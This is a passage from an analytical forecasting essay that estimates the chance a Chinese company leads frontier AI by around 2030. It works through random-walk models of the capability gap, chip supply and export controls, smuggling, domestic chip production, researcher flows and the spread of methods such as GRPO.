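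People can also bias the count by choosing its start date after seeing the results. China first topped the supercomputer list in November 2010. Counting only from that date keeps 16 of the 32 American-led lists and doubles the estimated chance of a Chinese lead after four years from 25 to 50 percent. A forecaster could reasonably choose this date because China is a serious competitor in AI today, but could also argue for starting in 1993. Someone who has already seen both answers can easily find reasons for the one they prefer.

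Before counting, the forecaster should define the reference class by writing down which technologies qualify, what measure decides the leader, which years to use and how to treat missing data. One possible rule is to take every technology in which an American company led worldwide in 2000, 2005, 2010 or 2015, according to a named set of industry statistics, and then look up the leader four years later. Because this rule sets the dates in advance, the count includes cases where the lead did not change. If a forecaster later changes the rule, it helps to report the result under both versions.

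### The gap as a random walk

Neither count accounts for the best Chinese model being about five months behind, which is the most relevant fact about the present. Laplace's rule would give the same answer if the gap were five years.

The simplest way to use the gap is to treat it as a random walk, in which each change is independent of earlier ones. Changes that widen the gap partly cancel those that narrow it, so the typical total change grows with the square root of time, as with the market shares in the previous section.

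Suppose the gap starts at five months, has no tendency to grow or shrink, and typically changes by four months in a year. After four years the typical change is 4 × √4, or eight months. For a Chinese company to be in front, the gap has to fall by more than five months, which is 0.625 of the typical change. On a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes the sum of many small random changes, the chance of this is 27 percent.

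If the gap also has a steady drift, the calculation needs one more term. Let *g* be the present gap in months, *d* the drift in months a year, *s* the typical change in one year and *T* the number of years. The chance that the gap is below zero at the end is

Φ(−(*g* + *dT*) / (*s*√*T*))

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets. If the gap widens by a month a year, its expected size after four years is nine months, and the chance falls to 13 percent. If it shrinks by a month a year, the expected gap is one month, and the chance rises to 45 percent.

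| Years ahead | Gap shrinks by 1 month a year | No drift | Gap grows by 1 month a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 percent | 24 percent | 12 percent |
| 4 | 45 percent | 27 percent | 13 percent |
| 5 | 50 percent | 29 percent | 13 percent |

The drift matters much more than the choice of year, and nobody knows how large it is. A drift of one month per year is too small to detect in the available data, since a single new model can change the measured gap by more than that.

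The assumed yearly change of four months agrees fairly well with the record. The five Chinese models in the earlier table on lags were 4.3, 3.8, 7.6, 6.0 and 5.3 months behind when they came out, between January 2025 and July 2026. The squares of the four changes add up to about 17.7. Dividing by the one and a half years they cover and taking the square root gives about 3.5 months. This estimate rests on only four changes, and some of the movement is measurement error. The chance after four years would be 11 percent if the typical yearly change were two months, and 34 percent if it were six.

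Uncertainty about today's gap has a similar effect. A forecaster who is sure the gap is three months gets 35 percent, and one who is sure it is eight months gets 16 percent. One who thinks it is probably about five months, but could be three or eight, still gets roughly 27 percent, because the two errors nearly cancel and four years of random changes matter more.

A random walk also gives the chance that a Chinese company leads at some point in the four years. If there is no drift, a gap that has reached zero is equally likely to end above or below zero. So for every path that ends with a Chinese company in front, there is another that reaches zero but ends with the company behind. The chance of reaching zero at some point is therefore about twice the 27 percent chance of leading at the end, or 53 percent.

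### Two trend lines from July 2026

Some analysts estimate the drift by drawing a line through each country's past scores and extending it. scaling01 did this in July 2026, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Chinese line crosses the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the lines never cross on the ECI.

The indexes use different tests, which affects the slopes as well as the present gap. scaling01 notes that developers can easily train models for the skills in the Artificial Analysis index because the tests are public. The index also has a maximum score of 100, which could make American progress look slower as the models approach it. But when scaling01 adjusted for this, Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of improvement than the American companies.

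Trend lines fitted to each company's ECI scores show why it is hard to pass a group of leaders. Z.ai was improving by 16.2 points a year and OpenAI by 14.3. Z.ai's best model was about nine points below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that summer, so catching up at those rates would take nearly five years. But Anthropic was improving by 18.1 points a year, or 25 if the calculation includes Claude Mythos Preview, so Z.ai could overtake OpenAI without ever becoming the leading developer.

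Trend lines like these are unreliable because most companies have only a handful of models, so one strong release can change a slope by several points a year. They are also subject to selection bias. scaling01 points out that Moonshot and Z.ai stand out because their risky bets worked, and that the recent period may simply have been a lucky one. A forecaster who extended the fastest-rising Chinese line in early 2025 would have chosen DeepSeek instead.

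The same fits have Moonshot overtaking Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027, a forecast that people can at least check soon. In early December, Moonshot's best model was 12th on that index. Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since July, so the old trend lines no longer apply exactly.

The disagreement between the indexes is a reason to use a small drift or none in a forecast to 2030. Two years of data can't reliably show what will happen over the next four. The ECI's trend should count for more because the recommended question uses that index, but extrapolating straight lines isn't nearly enough to conclude "never".

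### Why catching up is easier than passing

A random walk assumes that the last month of the gap is as easy to close as the first. This is unlikely when the follower learns from the leader. A company that is a year behind knows which methods worked for others and can skip many of the failed experiments, but a company that is level has nobody to learn this from. scaling01 gives this advantage as one possible reason why Chinese models have recently improved faster than American ones.

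Suppose a follower closes half of the remaining gap every year just by learning from the leader. A five-month gap shrinks to 2.5 months after one year, 1.25 after two, about 0.6 after three and about 0.3 after four. The follower never gets in front, although extending a straight line through the first two figures would predict a takeover at the end of the second year.

In practice the gap may settle well above zero, because the leader keeps moving and the follower needs time to copy each advance. When the follower falls further behind, it has more to copy and can close some of the distance. When it gets close, it has less to copy and slows down. A forecaster can add this to the random walk as a pull towards a normal gap of, say, five months. If *k* is the strength of the pull per year, the typical distance from the normal gap after *T* years is

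*s* × √((1 − e^(−2*kT*)) / (2*k*))

With *k* = 1, half of any departure from five months disappears in about eight months. The typical departure after four years is then 2.8 months instead of eight, and the chance that a Chinese company leads falls from 27 to 4 percent. With a weaker pull toward five months, the chance is 10 percent for *k* = 0.5 and 17 percent for *k* = 0.25.

The record is consistent with a pull of this kind, but it is too short to rule out a random walk. In Epoch AI's figures, the Chinese lag has returned to the middle of its range each time it has moved away, and it has never reached zero.

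There are also reasons not to make the pull too strong. A follower can stop copying and take the lead, as Japanese chipmakers did when they started early on the next generation after years just behind the Americans. AI scores also move in jumps. Kimi K3 scored more than six points above Moonshot's previous best model, released three months earlier, while the American lead over K3 was 5.2 points. Another jump of that size could put a Chinese company in front for a few weeks if it came just before the next American release. Such brief leads raise the chance of leading at some point more than the chance of leading on a fixed date.

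### Choosing the starting figure

For a single date four years away, 15 percent is a reasonable starting probability that a Chinese company will lead frontier AI. The random walk's 27 percent is too high if followers learn from leaders, and the 4 percent from a strong pull relies too heavily on a pattern that may not last. The record in supercomputing supports a figure above 15 percent, but it deserves less weight because a single government purchase can decide first place. AI's record gives about 5 to 13 percent if foreign leads last a year, and more if they last longer.

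A starting probability anywhere from 5 to 30 percent is defensible before adjusting for chips, money or policy. Choosing 2029, 2030 or 2031 changes the figure by only two or three points. The starting probability of a lead at any time before the end of 2030 should be much higher, at around 35 percent.

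## Compute: chips, export controls and electricity

China's chip shortage is the strongest reason to go below the starting figure of 15 percent. Today's shortage is part of the reason Chinese models are about five months behind, and the 15 percent already accounts for it. A forecaster should therefore adjust the figure only for how the shortage is likely to change by 2029 to 2031.

### How compute turns into capability

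With more chips, a developer can train a larger model, or train one of the same size on more data. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. If past trends continue, a single training run could soon use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Huawei's total production for 2026 comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents.

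Researchers also need chips to test new ideas, many of which fail. OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, according to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Serving users takes additional chips, but users' payments help to buy more of them.

A rough formula shows how far behind a shortage of chips would put a follower if nothing else mattered. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a follower with 1/*R* as much has the amount that the leader had this many months ago:

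12 × ln *R* / ln *g*

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, about a fourfold increase. At that rate, a company with a fifth of OpenAI's compute would be 14 months behind, and one with a tenth would be 20 months behind.

### Who has the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding a median estimate for those brings China's total to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent.

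An older estimate by the AI Futures Project put the United States' share of advanced chips in 2024 at 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and everyone else's at 10 percent. The group expected little change through 2027, but China's share now looks smaller than 15 percent. A forecast for 2031 could still reasonably use 15 percent for China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that figure, up from about 11 percent today, but it measures compute by electricity use, which overstates the computing power of less efficient chips.

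Google owns more AI chips than any other company. At the end of 2025 it had about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as all of China. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, so its AI lab may have no more compute than OpenAI.

ByteDance, probably the largest user of compute in China, takes up about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). If it also has a fifth of the country's AI chips, it has about 370,000 H100-equivalents in China, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. ByteDance also rents chips abroad, so its total is higher.

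The formula gives a lag of 13 months for 370,000 against 1.7 million, and a longer one for a smaller company such as DeepSeek. The actual lag of five months suggests that efficient methods and learning from the leader offset about two-thirds to three-quarters of the disadvantage. If this continues, a change in the compute ratio will change the lag by only about 30 percent as much as the formula implies.

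### Concentration in one project

A country's total compute matters less if dozens of companies divide it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts to pool its chips in 2026 and puts two-thirds of them into a single national effort. Two-thirds of China's compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.7 million. For ByteDance to have that much at its present share of China's compute, China would need more than three times as many chips.

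Pooling chips would be difficult. Chinese companies need their chips to serve customers, owners of smuggled chips have good reason to hide them, and Huawei's and Nvidia's chips run different software. The companies still compete for supplies.

Chinese sites are also small. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, Horinger's expanded capacity will be less than 3 percent of the largest site's in early 2028.

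American compute is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, their share will double in two and a half years. The gap between the leading US and non-US companies could therefore widen even if each country's share of compute stays the same.

### Permitted imports

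In January 2026 the US government began deciding case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, after previously refusing almost all such licences, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must show, among other things, that American customers have enough supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

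It is unclear how many chips will reach China. Beijing can also limit imports, as it did with an older Nvidia chip, the H20, after Washington allowed sales again in 2025.

The value of these licences will also shrink quickly. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so three million H200s would be 13 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 but about 3 percent in 2028. Unless Washington keeps allowing newer chips, permitted imports will not matter much around 2030.

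### Smuggling

Smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated total smuggling in two ways. First, they took the cases described in indictments and news investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted that figure up for undetected smuggling and down for doubtful allegations. Second, they multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates rely on some of the same cases, and nobody knows what proportion of smuggling goes undetected.

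About 480,000 of the H100-equivalents arrived in 2025, or 3 to 4 percent of the compute the world added that year. The same share of Nvidia's expected output in 2028 would be 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents. Stricter enforcement could keep the figure far lower. US prosecutors have already charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over a scheme involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

### Chips made in China

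Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

#### Memory

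High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit. It consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026.

Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest need stockpiled or smuggled HBM. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding its HBM production from about 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. But if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than now, while Nvidia's output would roughly quadruple.

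#### Lithography and yields

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the EUV machines that TSMC uses. It prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

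Defects are especially costly on large chips. If they occur at random with density *D*, the share of chips of area *A* that work is

e^(−*DA*)

SMIC does not publish its yields, but suppose 70 percent of its phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. With the same density of defects, only 12 percent of chips would work at 800 square millimetres. About 18 percent would work at 665 square millimetres, the size of the processors in Huawei's previous AI chip, and 35 percent at 400, the size it uses now. This probably explains why Huawei made the processors smaller.

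#### Output by 2030

In an optimistic scenario, China's HBM capacity would grow 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. CXMT's expected expansion would provide about half that capacity, enough for very roughly 6 to 9 million. Other designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, compete for the same memory and could add perhaps another 50%.

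Nvidia could make nearly 100 million in 2028. If Nvidia's output then grew by only 50 percent a year, Huawei's share in the optimistic scenario would still be just 5 to 8 percent in 2030.

Huawei hopes to get round the lithography problem by stacking layers of circuits. It plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030 and aims for the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips in 2028, using a much denser process than Huawei's for each layer.

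Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. In a later sign of progress, Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

### Rented computing power and the November rule

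Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres. The British company Nscale has signed about $3 billion of such agreements with Tencent, ByteDance and others, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Tencent's part covers about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia.

A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using remote access to avoid limits on chip shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of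 total processing performance.

This unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Tencent's chips in Indonesia would total more than 25 times the limit.

Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Those that already provide more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make chips for unapproved designers. In 2024 Huawei used another company to obtain about $500 million of processors from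 TSMC.

The rule could still change, since the government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Its effect also depends on how many licences officials grant.

Congress may go further. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, and the Senate has its own version (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). A law would be harder for a later administration to reverse than a rule. Members have also proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking tools. Controls on tools may matter most for a forecast to 2031, because China can still import many of the machines it needs for stacking chips, and new controls on them could delay Huawei's plans for 2030.

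### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report on the rule's effects published in The Business Times, relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but released GLM-5.4 instead. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. One of the people blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new restrictions could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

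Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

A longer interval between releases would increase the average gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a company's models are five months behind at release. With a release every six months, the company is eight months behind on average, because the gap grows until the next release. With a release every 12 months, it is 11 months behind on average. The gap for China as a whole would grow by less than three months, since its companies release models at different times. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

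These reports are a reason to expect a wider gap in 2027, but they are weak evidence about 2030. Moonshot's warning depends on a complete loss of access, which has not happened. Companies also have an incentive to stress the damage while the government is still taking comments. The table shows how much compute each source might supply by 2030.

| Source | Latest figure | Possible supply per year around 2030, in H100-equivalents |
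|---|---|---|
| Permitted imports | Case-by-case licences for H200-class chips | 0 to 3 million, or more if Washington allows newer chips |
| Smuggling | 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 | 0.5 to 4 million |
| Rented overseas chips | $3 billion of agreements with Nscale alone | Very little under a strict rule, several million without one |
| Huawei's chips | 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | 6 to 9 million, or 12 to 18 million in the optimistic scenario |

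The 2030 figures are rough, and the sources of chips can partly substitute for each other. If Chinese companies could buy or rent plenty of Nvidia chips, they would have less reason to smuggle them or to use Huawei's. For comparison, OpenAI alone would have 15 to 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if its compute grew three- to fourfold a year.

### Spending and electricity

Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. By comparison, Goldman Sachs projects that all Chinese internet companies combined will invest about $70 billion in data centres, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl.

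Chinese companies also get less processing speed for their money when they buy domestic chips. Epoch AI assumes that the best version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much processing speed from Nvidia but the same memory bandwidth, which matters more for some of the work of serving users. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* points out that buildings are cheaper in China, where labour costs less and construction is faster. But chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre.

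China's clearest advantage is in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and can connect new sites faster. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, including sites that don't run AI. ServerNews reports that another 20 gigawatts are under way in China. The American lead is a little over two to one in data-centre capacity but about seven to one in AI compute, so China is much shorter of chips than of data-centre capacity.

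Plentiful power lets China use less efficient chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, around two and a half times as much as Colossus 2, judging by the power figures in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At Horinger's rate, 15 million H100-equivalents would need about 31 gigawatts, which China could probably build by the early 2030s. However, extra electricity can't make up for a lack of chips. The extra electricity would help China more if power shortages left American companies with chips they couldn't run.

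### The argument that compute decides the matter before 2030

The AI Futures Project argues that China will stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028 because it can't get enough compute in time. Chinese chip factories need years to catch up with TSMC. A large supply of researchers can't make up for the shortage, because they need chips to test their ideas. In the group's model, a thousand times as many excellent researchers, all AI systems, would speed up progress by only 25 times. China might have two to four times as much human talent as the United States, but that advantage would make far less difference.

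This argument depends on timing. The group expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research, in 2027 or 2028. If it comes then, the side with more compute can turn a small lead into a large one before Chinese chipmakers catch up. If it comes in the 2030s, the group agrees that China will be "in a strong position". China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if export controls are weakly enforced, but strict controls that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. In the discussion under *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a defender of the scenario gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, helped by its own EUV machines and by American power shortages.

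Epoch AI's newer figures support the first half of the argument but suggest that the timing in the second half is too early. Huawei will probably still be three to four years behind in chip performance in 2030, and its stacked AI chips will only just have arrived. A model released in December 2030 will mostly depend on chips made before then. If China becomes stronger in the 2030s, much of the benefit will come after the period Li asks about.

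### Replies to the compute argument

Critics point out that Moonshot built Kimi K3 while the controls were in force. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) cites analysts who said the model showed the limits of US chip controls. K3 shows that a Chinese company could come within about five months of the frontier under the controls of early 2026. But those controls still allowed companies to rent chips abroad, and Moonshot's warning about its release schedule suggests that it relied heavily on doing so. K3 is therefore weaker evidence about what Chinese companies can do if the November rule works.

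The argument that scarcity makes engineers more efficient is partly right, since Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than their share of compute would suggest. DeepSeek is the usual example, but the AI Futures Project notes that DeepSeek's costs were probably about $1.6 billion, not the $6 million in early reports, and that it bought many of its chips before the controls tightened. American companies can also copy efficient methods once published and use them with far more chips, so efficiency is more likely to keep the gap small than to put a Chinese company in front.

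The controls may also speed up Chinese chipmaking by giving Huawei customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Huawei can fix the software faults that developers find and improve its next chips. This is a good reason not to assume that the controls will work forever. Before 2030, though, the shortage of memory limits Huawei's output however many customers it has.

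### Adjusting the estimate

The leading American company's compute advantage over its best-equipped Chinese rival will probably be about twice as large in 2030 as it is now, because American compute is becoming more concentrated, China has used up its stockpile of memory, and the November rule restricts rentals. Rising Chinese chip production should keep the advantage from growing much more than that.

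Under the formula, doubling the ratio adds six months to the lag. Chinese companies seem to offset about 70 percent of their disadvantage, so the real increase would be about two months. In the random walk from the previous section, widening the gap from five months to seven lowers the chance of a Chinese lead after four years from 27 to 20 percent. The same proportional reduction lowers the starting figure from 15 to 11 percent.

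| American compute advantage in 2030, compared with today's | Change in the lag | Chance of a Chinese lead on a fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 2 months shorter | 19 percent |
| The same | None | 15 percent |
| Twice as large | 2 months longer | 11 percent |
| Three times as large | 3 months longer | 9 percent |

Compute has a fairly small effect in this calculation because Chinese companies have so far offset so much of their shortage. If they lose some of the ways they do this, the same shortage will set them back further. The formula also assumes that the leader's compute keeps growing fourfold a year. If growth slows, a given compute ratio corresponds to a longer lag.

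Several findings would justify moving the 11 percent:

| Finding | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Officials enforce the November rule strictly, and Moonshot goes a year without a major release | Down 2 |
| The government withdraws the rule or grants most licences | Up 2 |
| Washington allows millions of Nvidia's newest chips into China each year | Up 4 |
| Beijing pools most of the country's AI chips in one project | Up 6 |
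| A Chinese company trains a model close to the frontier entirely on domestic chips | Up 2 |
| China uses its own EUV machines in mass production by 2029 | Up 1 for 2029, up 3 for 2031 |
| Power shortages or a loss of investors' confidence hold back American data centres for several years | Up 4 |

These changes overlap, so adding them together would double-count some of their effects. A war or blockade around Taiwan is harder to include in the estimate. It would cut off most of Nvidia's supply, while SMIC's factories in mainland China might keep working. But Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

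## Talent, research methods, distillation and money

Chinese companies are closer to the frontier than their chip supply alone would allow because they have capable researchers, use methods that other laboratories have already tested and, according to US officials, use answers collected from American models. The 11 percent estimate should change if any of these becomes easier or harder to get before 2030.

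### Where top researchers train and work

The usual way to count top AI researchers is to look up who wrote the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, traces more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors from 2025 and compares them with authors from 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives similar figures for a sample of 675 authors from 2019.

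| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29 percent | 46 percent | 57 percent |
| Work in China | 11 percent | 27 percent | 41 percent |
| Work in the United States | 59 percent | 46 percent | 34 percent |
| Work in China, among those with a first degree from China | 37 percent | 57 percent | 69 percent |

China has gained by training more people and keeping them, not by attracting foreigners. Chinese graduates make up 57 percent of the 2025 sample, and 69 percent of them stayed in China. Those who stayed are 39 percent of the sample, while everyone working in China is 41 percent, so only about two points are left for people trained elsewhere. China now has a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports little success. For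 every American-trained researcher in China, 30 Chinese-trained ones work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who can train a frontier model, because the leading companies publish little of their best work. Google had more authors than any other institution in 2022 and Peking University had the most in 2025, but Google may be publishing less. Graduates of Chinese universities are also important to American companies. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) cites an Economist analysis in which 15 percent of the contributors to GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

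Few established researchers have gone back to China. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 Chinese-trained researchers who worked in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had moved to China and three were in other countries. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, so a single return can matter a lot.

A study by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, seems to contradict this. It examined the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that 70 percent of those who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. But people who write papers for a Chinese company are very likely to live in China, so this figure is weak evidence of how many researchers return overall. The study also found that 145 of the 271 authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside China, which is more useful because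 a tighter American visa policy can't deprive DeepSeek of people like them. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) also describes a growing number of returns, which a sample chosen in 2019 might miss.

US immigration policy has become less welcoming. In September 2025 President Trump set a $100,000 fee for companies that sponsor new skilled workers on H-1B visas. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026, and in August the Department of Homeland Security proposed a $103,265 fee on different legal grounds, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Homeland Security proposes H-1B fee* (2026). Trump has since extended the original fee to September 2027, Sen reports in *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, targets layoffs* (2026).

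A frontier developer can afford the fee, which is about the price of two or three of Nvidia's newest chips. Restrictions on Chinese graduate students are probably more harmful, but their effects take years to appear. A student who stays in China instead of starting a five-year American doctorate in 2026 would not have joined an American company until about 2031.

The measured gap already reflects where researchers work today, so a forecaster should adjust only for the trend. China's growing share of top authors justifies adding about one percentage point to the estimate.

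### How far researchers can replace chips

Extra researchers can only partly make up for a shortage of chips, because they need chips to test their ideas. A simple formula for the speed of research is

*L*^0.47 × *C*^0.53

*L* is the follower's number of equally good researchers and *C* is its compute, both as multiples of the leader's. The exponent of 0.47 roughly reproduces the AI Futures Project's estimate that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast.

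This formula may be too generous to researchers, because it sets no limit on what they can achieve with the same chips. An alternative is

2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*)

In this version, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the speed. The table gives results for a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute, which was roughly ByteDance's position against OpenAI at the end of 2025.

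| Follower's researchers, compared with the leader's | Research speed, first formula | Research speed, second formula |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 43 percent of the leader's | 33 percent |
| Twice as many | 59 percent | 36 percent |
| Four times as many | 82 percent | 38 percent |

Fourfold is a generous assumption, because by the NeurIPS count China as a whole has only 1.2 times as many top researchers as the United States. In both versions the follower's own research is slower than the leader's, so the follower can keep pace only if it also learns from others.

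Good researchers help most when they find ways to use less compute. According to ChinaTalk, Yang told the Beijing summit that Moonshot had used a training method called Muon to double how much its models learn from each token. Lin suggested designing the next model and the next chip together. Alibaba had a chance to do this in 2021, when its chip team asked Lin whether models would still use the same basic design, the Transformer, in three years. Lin said he wasn't sure he would still work there. The design did not change, and Lin now regrets not pushing the chip team harder.

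### How methods spread

Methods reach other companies in several ways. A paper explains the steps, and an open-weight model lets anyone examine the finished design. New employees bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. Even a closed model's release proves that a result is possible, and Yao thinks Chinese teams can usually work out a proven method within months.

US companies also adopt methods developed in China. Su Jianlin and colleagues at a Shenzhen company introduced rotary position embedding in *RoFormer* (2021). The method encodes each word's position by rotating the numbers that represent the word, so that the model's comparison of two words reflects the distance between them. Google used it in PaLM, and Meta used it in Llama.

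DeepSeek's researchers described another widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A company that trains a model by trial and error usually needs a second large model to estimate how well each answer should have scored. DeepSeek's method instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward *r* with the group:

(*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

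Suppose the model gives eight answers, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Scoring answers against the group's average saves the memory and compute that the second model would need. Microsoft and Nvidia have trained reasoning models this way.

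Neither invention put a Chinese company in first place, because American companies could adopt both. To lead through its own discovery, a Chinese company would have to keep it secret for a while or find one that is hard to copy. Secrecy is harder if the company publishes its model's weights.

### The search for a new paradigm

Chinese researchers doubt that their companies take enough risks. Yao said people prefer problems that someone has already solved to problems such as long-term memory and continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its release. Nobody knows whether current methods can solve these. Yao also criticised Chinese companies for caring too much about leaderboards and praised DeepSeek for caring less. Tang warned that success with open models can hide a widening gap with the US, since most American models are closed.

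Tang and Lin both said that younger researchers are more willing to take risks. Chinese universities once had almost no AI chips while companies had ten thousand, but Tang thinks companies may now have only about ten times as many. Yao said that research cultures differ more among American laboratories than between China and the United States.

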